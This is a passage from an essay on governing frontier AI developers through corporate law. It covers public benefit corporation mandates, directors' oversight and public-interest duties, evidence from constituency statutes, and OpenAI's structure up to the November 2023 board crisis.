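No state or federal bill appears to require AI developers to be PBCs. The Grunin Center found only three state bills on social-enterprise forms in 2025. Mississippi's legislature declined for the ninth year in a row to create even an optional benefit corporation, Rhode Island considered repealing a related form, and Indiana passed a law about organisations that employ people who struggle to find work. By contrast, California considered a bill, AB 501, that would have prevented some large nonprofits from converting into business corporations, including PBCs, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025).

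Some legal scholars have considered making a corporate form compulsory. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) propose lighter regulation or public contracts for developers with better governance. They describe an "extreme version" of this policy that would "allow only entities with a preferred structure to develop AI", perhaps through a federal charter. They consider the PBC too weak by itself to be that structure. Weiss asks whether developers should be "encouraged, or even required" to adopt arrangements like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and is sceptical.

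OpenAI has recommended something similar, but not as a legal requirement. According to Brave New Coin, its April 2026 policy paper argued that frontier AI companies should adopt public-benefit governance structures. OpenAI's web page introducing the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, considers the proposals largely non-binding and contrasts them with the company's opposition to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans. OpenAI is also already a PBC, so it would not have to change its own form to follow the recommendation.

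In *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, Marquis (2025) proposes requiring existing public benefit corporations (PBCs) to adopt "specific, measurable, and time-bound objectives", publish detailed annual reports and accept independent audits. This would do more at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are already PBCs, than a mandate to become one, but it would do nothing at Google or Meta unless they became PBCs. Combining the two requirements would cover all four companies.

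### Why a state mandate would leak

Marquis wants the states to act because he sees no prospect of federal oversight. But a state that tried to require every frontier developer to be a public benefit corporation would conflict with the internal affairs doctrine. Under that doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a company, its directors and its stockholders, wherever its offices and customers are. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but Delaware law sets their directors' duties. Without the doctrine, a company that operates in fifty states might have to follow fifty versions of those duties.

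California has tried to get around this through its corporations code, which applies some of the state's stockholder protections to companies that are incorporated elsewhere but have most of their business and stockholders in California. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), an investor relied on that law to demand a separate vote on a merger, which would have let it block the deal. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the demand because Examen was a Delaware corporation. Delaware's courts would probably also refuse to apply a Californian law that told the directors of Delaware companies to balance profit against public safety.

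If Delaware passed the mandate itself, a developer's stockholders could vote to reincorporate in another state, and the duty would end when the move took effect. The Trade Desk, an advertising-technology company, left Delaware for Nevada by such a vote. Its charter required a two-thirds vote for certain changes, but in 2024 the Court of Chancery allowed the move by a simple majority because the clause did not mention reincorporation. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and could approve such a move alone.

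A state has more power over what companies sell within its borders. California could refuse to let anyone sell a frontier model there without PBC status, although developers would no doubt challenge the law. But a legislature willing to go that far could require the safety tests directly instead of relying on directors to order them.

### The Accountable Capitalism Act

Congress could stop companies from moving their charters from state to state by requiring federal charters. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, introduced in 2018, is the most complete general model. It would require every American company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to obtain a charter from a new office in the Department of Commerce. Directors would have to consider the interests of workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders, a duty Warren took from state benefit corporation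 laws.

The bill would also have employees elect at least 40 percent of the directors. Directors and executives could not sell company shares within five years of receiving them, or within three years of a share buyback. Political spending would need the approval of three-quarters of the directors and three-quarters of the shareholders. If a company repeatedly and egregiously broke the law, the federal office could revoke its charter at the request of a state attorney general. Neither chamber of Congress has voted on the bill.

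Some of it would work badly for AI. A revenue threshold could miss a young developer that trains powerful models on investors' money, so a threshold based on computing power or spending would work better. Employee directors might not favour restraint, as the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI suggests. McDonnell and Rozenshtein instead suggest that the government or AI safety organisations appoint one or a few directors. Revoking a company's charter would be a severe penalty, but it would apply only to illegal conduct, so releasing an untested model would not put the charter at risk unless another law required the test.

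### Pretext or shield

McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that companies can treat the public as a "mere pretext" while they pursue profit, and that PBC status will hardly slow them down. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit shareholder of Patagonia, a clothing company that is also a PBC, told Latsonas that the status can slip into "greenwashing completely". Marquis calls its use by AI companies "ethics-washing". In July 2025 he gave xAI as his example of a PBC, more than a year after the company had dropped the status. If a professor who writes about corporate accountability could miss the change, the public was learning little from the label.

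In Capitol Weekly's *Ensuring AI is democratic by design*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane defends the form on the grounds that it lets the company consider everyone with a stake in AI instead of focusing on quarterly returns. He exaggerates the contrast when he says that ordinary companies are required to optimise for shareholder return, since the business judgment rule protects their boards too. Weiss adds that venture investors rarely sue founders, because a reputation for doing so would lose them future deals. Investors can also sign away some of their claims in advance.

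Those waivers do not cover directors who deliberately sacrifice shareholder wealth for safety, so the PBC form adds protection here. A director who, like Henry Ford, openly put other goals ahead of shareholder profit would take a legal risk in an ordinary corporation but very little in a PBC. The PBC form would also help protect a board that, when selling the company, chose a careful buyer over the highest bidder.

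But a willing board can get that protection today, because 42 states and the District of Columbia offer some version of the public benefit corporation. A mandate would add only developers that have chosen not to become one. At Meta, for instance, Zuckerberg would elect the same directors as before.

A mandate could still keep willing companies from giving up PBC status under pressure. It might also help them raise money. Weiss argues that unusual structures make capital and talent more expensive, and a careful developer's structure would no longer be unusual if every rival had it. The benefit would be small for PBCs, since Weiss also finds that investors see them as close to ordinary corporations. A mandate would remove a larger disadvantage if it required stronger controls, such as an independent body with power to block a release. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that even such controls could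 give regulators a false sense of security and lead to less oversight than AI needs.

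## Duties to the public and wider rights to sue

Even at a public benefit corporation (PBC), outsiders cannot sue the directors. This includes, for example, a hospital that criminals attack using the company's model. Three stronger reforms would put more pressure on directors. Legislators could give them a fiduciary duty to the public, or a duty to put preventing catastrophic harm above profit. They could also let more people sue to enforce whatever duties exist. The table gives a simple version of each reform.

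| Reform | Who owes what to whom | Who can sue | What they must prove | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty to the public | Directors owe the public care and loyalty, as well as the stockholders | Government lawyers, or citizens if the statute allows it | Directors ignored the danger to the public or weighed it unreasonably | A court order, damages or penalties |
| Duty to prevent catastrophe | Directors owe the public, or the company, a refusal to approve a serious risk of disaster at any profit | A regulator, an attorney general or stockholders | The risk was too high, and directors knew or should have known | An order to stop, and loss of pay or gains |
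| Wider standing | Directors and companies owe the same duties as before | Attorneys general, employees or citizens | The same breach, and in federal court usually a personal injury | An order, or penalties paid to the government |

### The duty to monitor

Delaware directors already owe one duty that bears directly on safety. It is named after *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that paid about $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must make a good-faith attempt to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Stockholders can sue on the company's behalf to enforce this duty, and any damages go to the company. They rarely win, because they have to show bad faith. The law professors Armour and Gordon (2014) explain in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* that directors are liable only if they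 "utterly failed" to create a monitoring system or consciously ignored it.

The Delaware Supreme Court gave the duty more force in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, a privately held ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019) notes that the board had no committee on food safety. The defence pointed out that Blue Bell had complied with food regulations, but the court replied that this did not show the directors themselves were monitoring safety. It said they had to "make a good faith effort—i.e., try", as quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical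 Subjects* (2019).

Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let most of the case proceed on allegations that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash, in October 2018, and ignored warning signs between then and the second, in March 2019 (D&O Diary, 2021). The directors settled for $237.5 million (JD Supra), roughly 1 percent of the approximately $22.5 billion that the crashes had cost Boeing by 2020 (Quimbee, *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). The money went to Boeing, and the victims' families had to bring their own claims.

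Regulators had already set safety requirements for both companies. Blue Bell had to follow food-safety rules, and Boeing needed government certification for its aircraft. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* lists two other cases in which judges applied *Marchand*, one about a drug company's compliance with federal drug rules and the other about a car-parts company's financial reporting. Those two companies also had legal obligations for their boards to monitor. By contrast, when Citigroup's stockholders complained in 2009 that directors had failed to watch the bank's exposure to risky mortgages, the Court of Chancery treated this as business risk and dismissed that claim.

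If no law requires an AI developer to test its models, its board can refuse its safety staff's request for three more months and still satisfy *Caremark*. Directors risk personal liability if a statute does require the tests and they never ask whether anyone ran them. *Caremark* therefore adds some enforcement when a legislature passes a safety rule, but adds little without one.

### A safety committee on every board

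In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose a reform that would fill the kind of gap found at Blue Bell. They want states to amend their corporate law to require an AI safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. Its three members would be independent directors with expertise in AI safety, drawn from universities, AI labs and private companies. The committee would monitor risks with help from inside and outside experts, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require regular audits. Fan and Nguyen model it on the audit committees of listed companies. They admit that it would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but think the danger justifies the expense.

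A committee like this would make it harder for directors to claim that nobody had told them about a danger, because the minutes would record its warnings. It would also help directors defend themselves. Under the proposal the committee advises the board and has no veto, so a board could set it up, read its report, release the model anyway and still show that it had tried, which is most of what *Caremark* requires.

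The safety committee's instructions are also narrower than its name suggests. Fan and Nguyen ask it to study AI's risks and benefits "to the corporation", and describe the board as working for the shareholders' benefit. The damage to the hospital would count only if it led to lawsuits against the developer or lost it customers. An audit committee can rely on detailed accounting rules and on outside auditors who must apply them, but a safety committee would have to choose many of its own standards. Its members might also own shares in a rival or hope to work for the developer. And because the proposal covers only start-ups, it would not apply to Google or Meta.

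### A fiduciary duty to the public

OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles, says that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Latsonas doubts that such a broad duty can constrain anyone. He contrasts it with *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), in which a New York court held that a businessman should have told his partner about a valuable new lease and let him share in it. The judges knew who owed the duty, to whom he owed it and what he had kept for himself. Like a PBC's broadly worded mission, a duty to humanity is weak because directors could claim to be honouring it whatever they decided.

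A narrower duty would be easier to apply. *Misalignment* (Schwarcz, 2015) proposes one for financial firms whose collapse could damage the whole economy. Their managers would keep their duty to investors but also owe the public a duty not to take excessive risks of such a collapse. They could meet it by comparing a project's expected value to investors with its expected cost to the public. In Schwarcz's example, a project has an 80 percent chance of earning investors $50 million and a 20 percent chance of losing them $20 million, for an expected value of $36 million. If the project fails, the firm has a 10 percent chance of failing too, at a cost to the public of $500 million. The expected public cost is therefore 20 percent of 10 percent of $500 million, or $10 million.

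Schwarcz would allow the project because the investors' gain is considerably larger than the public's expected loss. If the collapse cost the public $1.5 billion, the expected loss would rise to $30 million and the project might count as excessive risk-taking. The government would estimate the cost of a collapse, and managers would estimate the rest.

The method is much less reliable for an AI model. Suppose an early release is worth $400 million to investors, and a disaster would cost the public $1 trillion. If skipping the last tests adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the expected public cost is $100 million and the release might pass. If the added chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is $1 billion and the release clearly fails. No record of past AI disasters exists to help choose between the two probabilities, and the people with the most information work for the developer.

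The best-known objection to such duties comes from Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel's *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991), which argues that a manager who must serve both shareholders and the community is accountable to neither, since any decision that hurts one group can be defended as a service to the other. PBC directors already have this freedom. Schwarcz replies that his duty covers only damage to the whole economy, and that the law has long limited private bargains that seriously harm outsiders. He also points to Iceland, where a statute appears to require managers of some financial firms to serve both shareholders and the national economy. His formula answers the objection better than the Icelandic wording, because a director who must put both interests into one calculation cannot simply choose between them afterwards. But directors who supply their own probabilities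 still have a lot of room to reach the answer they want.

### A duty that ranks above profit

A duty to put preventing catastrophe before profit would give directors one clear priority. OpenAI accepted something similar for its safety and security decisions when it restructured in 2025. It is hard to decide how much risk should trigger the duty. If any risk were enough, no developer could release a powerful model, and Schwarcz rejects the strictest form of the precautionary principle for a similar reason. A usable statute would have to define a catastrophe, perhaps by a number of deaths, and set either a maximum risk or a list of precautions.

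Armour and Gordon have the most detailed plan for holding directors liable for dangerous risks, although they wrote it for large banks. When such a bank fails, the losses spread to other companies, so investors who own shares across the market lose far more than their stake in the bank. These investors would want the bank to take less risk than its own share price encourages. Armour and Gordon therefore trust shareholders to sue on the public's behalf. Shareholders could sue after a large loss, such as the $6 billion that JPMorgan Chase lost on its "London Whale" trades, without waiting for the bank to collapse.

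They would treat two groups differently:

- **Executives and controlling shareholders**, who profit when risk-taking lifts the share price, would have to disclose the risks to an independent committee of the board. If they did not, or if the committee's review was inadequate, they would have to give back what they gained from the strategy, including share-based pay and dividends.
- **Other directors** would be liable for negligent oversight, up to an amount based on their earnings from the job. Insurance could not cover all of it.

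Unlike the *Caremark* duty, this one would cover business risks as well as illegal conduct, and following regulations or industry custom would not be a complete defence.

No director could pay for a financial crisis, but Armour and Gordon show why a much smaller penalty might still work, because the person who decides on a precaution bears only a small part of its cost. Suppose a three-month delay costs an AI developer $500 million. A director who owns 0.01 percent of the company bears $50,000 of that. If an early release carries a 10 percent chance of forfeiting $1 million in fees, the director's expected loss is $100,000, so waiting is cheaper. A founder who owns 5 percent bears $25 million of the cost of the delay, so the same penalty would have little effect. Only the obligation to give back gains might change the founder's decision.

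Critics doubt that judges can weigh catastrophic risks, which is one reason for the business judgment rule. But American judges used to do something similar for banks. In *Hun v. Cary* (1880), New York's highest court held the trustees of a savings bank liable for negligence, reasoning that slight neglect at a turnpike company might be gross neglect at a bank holding poor people's savings. This kind of liability faded after the federal government began insuring deposits in 1933. Armour and Gordon want to revive it. Judges would ask whether the board had identified, monitored and limited the serious risks, and would not be expected to calculate the odds of a crisis.

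That approach has a weakness for AI, because a reckless board could commission reports, hold meetings and then release the model anyway. A judge who examined the decision itself would face the same choice between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A statute could solve the problem by naming the tests a developer must complete, but most of the restraint would then come from that safety rule.

Armour and Gordon do not extend their plan beyond finance. A bank usually causes a crisis by losing money, so its shareholders suffer along with everyone else. An AI developer could stay profitable while criminals used its model against hospitals, and its shareholders would then have no loss to sue over. Even for banks, Armour and Gordon say they are more confident about the problem than about their solution.

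### Attorneys general and employees

Where shareholders have no reason to sue, somebody else must enforce the duty. An attorney general is the obvious candidate, because a state official can enforce state law in the state's courts without showing a personal injury. Latsonas notes that attorneys general already supervise charities, whose intended beneficiaries cannot sue. He thinks Delaware's attorney general could in principle also act against OpenAI for neglecting its duty to humanity, though the duty's vague wording would make such a case hard to win.

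Public officials sometimes pursue directors in large numbers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which takes over failed American banks, authorised suits against 1,216 people connected with 152 failed institutions between January 2009 and February 2017. Moll and Hill (2017), in *The Duty of Care of Bank Directors and Officers*, report that 100 of the 109 suits it filed had fully settled. The FDIC, however, sues for money that a bank has already lost. Britain's financial regulator had a broader power to punish executives who managed their banks carelessly, but by 2014 it had acted against only one senior banker over the large failures of the crisis. According to Armour and Gordon, he paid a $750,000 fine, about a fifth of what he had earned in one year. Armour and Gordon prefer private plaintiffs, who keep what they win and are less exposed to lobbying.

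Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a developer skipped a test. But many also hold shares, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identifies such employees as a source of pressure for profit. Schwarcz would reward whistleblowers and allow *qui tam* suits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the proceeds. Under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the federal government, the share can reach 30 percent. A researcher who could earn $30 million from a $100 million penalty might accept a loss on some shares. The law would have to impose financial penalties for this to work, because a court order to delay a model produces no money to divide. Logue, Thomas and Zhang (2026) favour civil penalties over criminal punishment for bankers, and similar penalties for AI developers would make *qui tam* rewards possible.

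### Citizen suits

Legislatures can give ordinary people broad rights to sue, as the US Congress did in environmental law. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, citizens can sue a factory that violates its pollution permit. They must give the factory and the government 60 days' notice, and they generally cannot sue if officials are already pursuing the violation diligently in court. A judge can order the factory to comply and to pay penalties to the US Treasury, and citizens who win can recover their legal costs. Exceeding the permit's limit is enough for a violation, so citizens do not have to show that the directors were careless or that the pollution harmed the river.

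Plaintiffs must still show that the violation affects them, because the Constitution lets federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has a real or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), members of a conservation group feared that American-funded projects abroad would harm endangered animals they hoped to see one day. The Supreme Court rejected their suit because they had no definite plans to travel, even though the statute let "any person" sue. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), people living near a South Carolina river had stopped fishing and swimming there because a waste plant was discharging too much mercury. The trial judge had found no proven harm to the river, but the Supreme Court let them sue because their reasonable fear had changed how they lived.

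A person worried about an AI catastrophe would be more like the plaintiffs in *Lujan*. Nearly everyone shares the danger, and few people could show that one developer's skipped test had changed their daily lives. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm does not by itself support a claim for damages in federal court, though a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may justify an order to prevent the harm. Someone suing to stop a release would therefore need strong evidence of danger before the tests that might provide it were finished.

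Schwarcz's *qui tam* suits offer one way around the problem. In 2000 the Supreme Court accepted that a private plaintiff can sue over the government's injury under the False Claims Act, because the Act transfers part of the government's claim to the plaintiff. Schwarcz would apply the same reasoning to breaches of the public duty he proposes. A state could also let citizens sue in its own courts, because the federal rule on injury does not bind state courts.

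Neither method would settle what counts as a breach. The people who sued Laidlaw could use the company's own discharge reports to show that it had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times. Citizens who sued an AI developer for taking excessive risks would first have to persuade a judge of where the limit was.

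## What companies did when the law freed them from shareholder primacy

Since the 1980s, more than thirty American states, but not Delaware, have passed constituency statutes, a milder reform than a duty to the public. These statutes let directors weigh the interests of employees, customers, suppliers, local communities and others alongside those of shareholders. Ohio passed one in 1984 and Pennsylvania in 1990, when buyers were taking over companies against the wishes of their directors. Labour unions supported the statutes because they feared that the buyers would cut jobs. Iowa's version lets directors decide that such concerns outweigh the financial benefit to shareholders, which is roughly the freedom Henry Ford wanted.

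These laws allow restraint but don't require it, so they offer a test of the legal account. If shareholder primacy had been holding directors back, companies in these states should have treated non-shareholders better once the law changed.

### Who gained when companies were sold

Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, studied what directors obtained when they sold their companies to private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and have strong reasons to cut costs afterwards. Earlier research found that buyouts of listed companies reduce employment by 13 percent over two years, compared with similar firms. A board that cared about its workers would have had good reason to ask for protections for them.

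The sample covers 110 sales between 2000 and 2019, each worth at least $50 million, of companies incorporated in 17 states with constituency statutes. The three scholars read every merger agreement and the documents sent to shareholders before the vote. The directors were clearly able to bargain, since the typical negotiation lasted almost six months and 78 percent of the sales ended with better terms than the buyer first offered. Shareholders received an average of 30 percent more than the earlier share price. The median team of executives made $13 million on its shares and another $8 million in payments such as severance and cashed-out stock awards. Other people got much less:

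| Protection in the merger agreement | Share of the 110 sales |
|---|---|
| Limits on job cuts | Under 5 percent |
| Pay and benefits maintained for workers the buyer kept, usually for a year | 68 percent |
| A promise to keep the headquarters where it was | 8 percent |
| A promise to continue local investment or charity | 4 percent |
| Any protection for customers | 1 percent |
| Any protection for suppliers, creditors or the environment | None |

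Even these promises were weak, because 94 percent of the agreements expressly stopped workers and other outsiders from enforcing them. When Heinz was sold in 2013, the buyers promised to keep its headquarters and continue its local giving. Two months after the sale closed, the company announced 600 job cuts, 350 of them in Pittsburgh, its home city. Its executives had received about $214 million for their shares and $179 million in other payments.

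Bebchuk and his co-authors then tested other explanations for the pattern:

- **Unclear law.** Four states explicitly refuse to rank shareholders above everyone else. The 37 sales there look much like the rest.
- **Fear of *Revlon*'s highest-price rule.** Courts in six states have rejected it. In the 58 sales there, 95 percent of the agreements still put no limits on job cuts.
- **Shareholders' votes.** In 30 sales, the premium exceeded 25 percent and holders of more than 70 percent of the shares voted in favour, so the board probably had room to accept a lower price in return for protections. Only two of those agreements contained any, and both were minor.
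- **Old-fashioned attitudes.** The 16 sales from 2017 to 2019, when executives often talked about stakeholders, were no better.

They conclude that the directors' incentives explain the results. Directors and executives own shares and want good jobs after the sale, but they gain nothing from protecting workers they will no longer manage. In terms of the three limits, the law allowed protection and the price left enough money for it, but the people in control did not want it enough to pay for it.

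The study has no comparison group of sales in states without such statutes. The three scholars reply that they don't need one, because a law cannot have produced protections that don't exist. This argument is convincing about the terms of the sales, but it doesn't cover companies that never sold. A board might have used its new freedom to turn a buyer away for the workers' sake. The scholars think a board that cared about workers would more often have sold with protections attached, and they found almost no sales like that. Still, directors have the least reason to care about a company's future when they are selling it, and they might behave differently in an ordinary year.

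### Studies that found a change

Most other research on the statutes covers ordinary years. States passed the statutes at different times, so economists can compare how companies changed after a statute with how companies changed over the same period in states that had not passed one. If the first group went from 100 patents to 112 while the second went from 100 to 107, the estimated effect of the statute would be 5 patents, since the other 7 would probably have come anyway. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the statute.

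In *The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation*, Flammer and Kacperczyk (2016) found that companies produced significantly more patents after a statute loosened their directors' duties to shareholders. Other inventors also cited those patents more often, by at least 6.3 percent according to MIT News. Flammer and Kacperczyk attribute part of the effect to greater experimentation. Kacperczyk argues that people take more risks in their work when they feel secure. This is evidence that loosening directors' duties can change what a company does, but not that it leads to restraint. An AI developer whose researchers felt freer to try new ideas might build dangerous capabilities sooner.

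Evidence from banks bears more directly on safety. Leung, Song and Chen (2019), in *Does Bank Stakeholder Orientation Enhance Financial Stability?*, studied 939 listed American bank holding companies from 1986 to 2012. After a statute passed, the banks' total risk, measured from their share prices, fell by 6.6 percent relative to the average. Their Z-score, a measure of how far a bank is from insolvency, rose by 15.4 percent. The banks held more capital and shifted their lending towards safer borrowers. Average performance did not decline, and it improved at the banks that had been taking the most risk. In the 2007–09 crisis, banks already covered by a statute outperformed matched banks by 14 to 34 percentage points. That range is wide, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

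These statutes could also have reduced risk by making takeovers harder, since managers who no longer fear losing their jobs may prefer a quiet life. Leung and his co-authors found that the effect came mainly from statutes that cover ordinary decisions as well as takeovers, and that the laws barely changed a bank's chance of being bought. Both findings count against this explanation. The evidence that the result is not due to chance is weaker. When they assigned the statutes to random states and years 5,000 times, as many as one in ten of the random assignments may have shown a fall in risk as large as the real one.

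Economists have reused the same few dozen statutes to study many other outcomes. *Stakeholder Orientation and the Cost of Debt* (Gao, Li and Ma) found that banks charged companies lower interest margins, partly because takeovers became less likely. *Stakeholder orientation and insider trading* (Akbulut, Staer and Ucar, 2025) found that insiders became less likely to buy shares opportunistically. *Does stakeholder orientation mitigate shareholder-employee conflicts?* (Cumming, Lu and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the statutes can restrain companies that buy back shares while underfunding their pensions. But researchers who test enough outcomes against the same set of laws will find some effects by chance, and journals are more likely to publish those.

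Universal demand laws allow a more direct test of whether directors fear lawsuits. These laws require a stockholder to ask the board to act before suing on the company's behalf. Boards usually refuse, which makes such suits much harder to bring. Park, Lange and Jeon (2025), in *How shareholder litigation risk influences firm orientation toward stakeholders*, found that companies did more for stakeholders after their states passed these laws. The change was larger where shareholders had weaker rights and where outside directors owned less stock. So fear of lawsuits seems to hold some boards back, even though they would usually win under the business judgment rule. But removing that fear matters less when shareholders can still replace the directors, or when the directors own stock and would lose their own money.

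| Evidence | Law | Market pressure | Managers' incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bebchuk and colleagues | Freedom to protect others produced almost no protection | Generous prices left room to bargain; the study does not cover competition for customers | The best remaining explanation after the other tests |
| Flammer and Kacperczyk | Patents rose after the statutes | Not separated | Not separated from greater security against takeovers |
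| Leung and colleagues | Risk fell after the statutes | Banks cut risk while rivals in other states stayed under the old law | The tests count against a preference for a quiet life |
| Park and colleagues | Efforts for stakeholders rose when suits became harder | Not separated | The effect shrank where directors owned more stock |

### After the Business Roundtable's statement

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. It was signed by more than 180 chief executives, whose companies were together worth over $13 trillion. They promised to "deliver value" to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement included no targets or guidance on what a company should do when those groups wanted different things.

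Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, asked companies that had signed the statement who had approved the decision. Of the 48 that replied, only one said its board had. A board would normally vote on a real change in its company's purpose, so most signatories probably did not think they were making one. Bebchuk and Tallarita later checked the companies' governance documents and found that most still put shareholders first. When shareholders proposed that companies act on the statement, managements generally answered that it required no changes.

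Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared the signatories with other companies in the same industries and found that the signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often. The signatories' records mostly predate the statement, so the finding is better evidence about who signed than about what signing did. The statement changed neither the law nor executives' pay, so it cannot separate the legal account from the market account. It does show that chief executives can endorse a broader purpose while giving up almost nothing.

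### Benefit corporations

A PBC's directors must balance several interests, whereas a constituency statute only allows them to, so studies of PBCs ought to be more useful for AI. However, researchers have much less to work with, because most PBCs are private and their founders chose the form. A 2021 study of early investment in PBCs by Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that ordinary venture capital firms were willing to fund them. This suggests that PBCs can raise money, but it does not show whether they behave differently from other companies. A study of listed PBCs would have a tiny sample because there are so few.

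The online marketplace Etsy went public in 2015 while certified as socially responsible by the nonprofit B Lab. To keep the certification, it would have had to become a PBC. In 2017, under pressure from activist investors, Etsy's board replaced the chief executive and cut jobs, and the company later gave up the certification instead of converting. Delaware still required a two-thirds vote to convert at the time, which may have contributed to that choice.

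In 2020, shareholders of the French food company Danone voted almost unanimously to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a French legal status that writes social and environmental goals into a company's articles. Less than a year later, after investors complained that its returns lagged behind its rivals', the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change. Danone kept its mission, but the status did not protect Faber's job. Investors also had other complaints about his management, so the case is better evidence of their power than of their hostility to the mission.

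### Job cuts, bank failures and AI disasters

Workers who lose their jobs in a buyout are easy to identify, and the board knows roughly how many there are. Nobody at an AI developer can be sure that three more months of testing would prevent a disaster. If the tests find nothing, the directors cannot point to anyone they saved. Directors who gave up almost nothing for workers in their own city seem unlikely to give up more for strangers who may never be harmed. However, directors have a selfish reason to prevent an AI disaster, because it could ruin the company, whereas job cuts usually save it money.

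The bank study is the nearest match because it measures risk directly, but banks differ from AI developers in whom their failures hurt and how they compete. A bank's creditors lose money when it fails, and they can charge more or withdraw their funds if it looks unsafe. A hospital that criminals attack with an AI model has no such influence over the developer. The banking market also has room for many firms, and a cautious bank can still earn a steady income from safe borrowers. Leung and his co-authors' results therefore show that some firms can exercise restraint when their rivals are not bound by the same law, but a developer that expects the leader to take most of the market may have less room to do so.

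The evidence on company sales would apply most directly to a struggling AI developer that put itself up for sale. Its leaders would be negotiating over their shares and their next jobs, and the buyer would want to release the models quickly. Even if PBC status freed the leaders to accept a lower price in exchange for a promise to finish the safety tests, the buyouts suggest that they might not ask for one. They also suggest that such a promise would mean little unless the agreement gave someone outside the company the right to enforce it.

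## OpenAI's mission under market pressure, 2015 to 2026

The directors in the buyout study were free to protect outsiders but seldom did. OpenAI's directors had far more freedom, yet they could not uphold their dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI has since changed its legal structure under pressure from two attorneys general, and in 2026 it stopped some of its training runs. The company's history therefore bears on all three limits in the restraint formula.

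### The structure in force in 2023

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. By 2017 they feared that building AGI would cost more than donors would give. According to a 2026 court ruling, published by FindLaw as *Musk v. Altman*, Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, while the others leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there.

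OpenAI (2019) described the subsidiary as a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, whose main legal duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said it would merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritise, even if its investors got nothing. The nonprofit-law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) argue that the structure was designed to put the charitable purpose first but still needed a vigilant board.

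The cap limited first-round investors to 100 times their money, and anything above the caps went to the nonprofit. Microsoft's caps were lower multiples of its investments. It could earn $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, $12 billion on $2 billion in 2021 and $60 billion on $10 billion in 2023. Its total cap was $92 billion on $13 billion, and the 2023 cap was due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025.

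Caps this high did little to reduce what investors lost by waiting, because until profits reached the cap, a three-month delay hurt them as much as it would hurt shareholders in an ordinary company. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud computing supplier and had rights to use its technology.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman. In a public statement, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that evening. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

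On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that Altman's dismissal was not a response to wrongdoing or to the company's safety practices. He blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Investors pressed the directors to reverse their decision.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

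By the end of Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, three days after voting to dismiss Altman. The employees claimed that Microsoft had jobs for everyone, and that the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Reuters reported that the board had offered Altman's job to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and proposed merging the two companies. Amodei turned down both.

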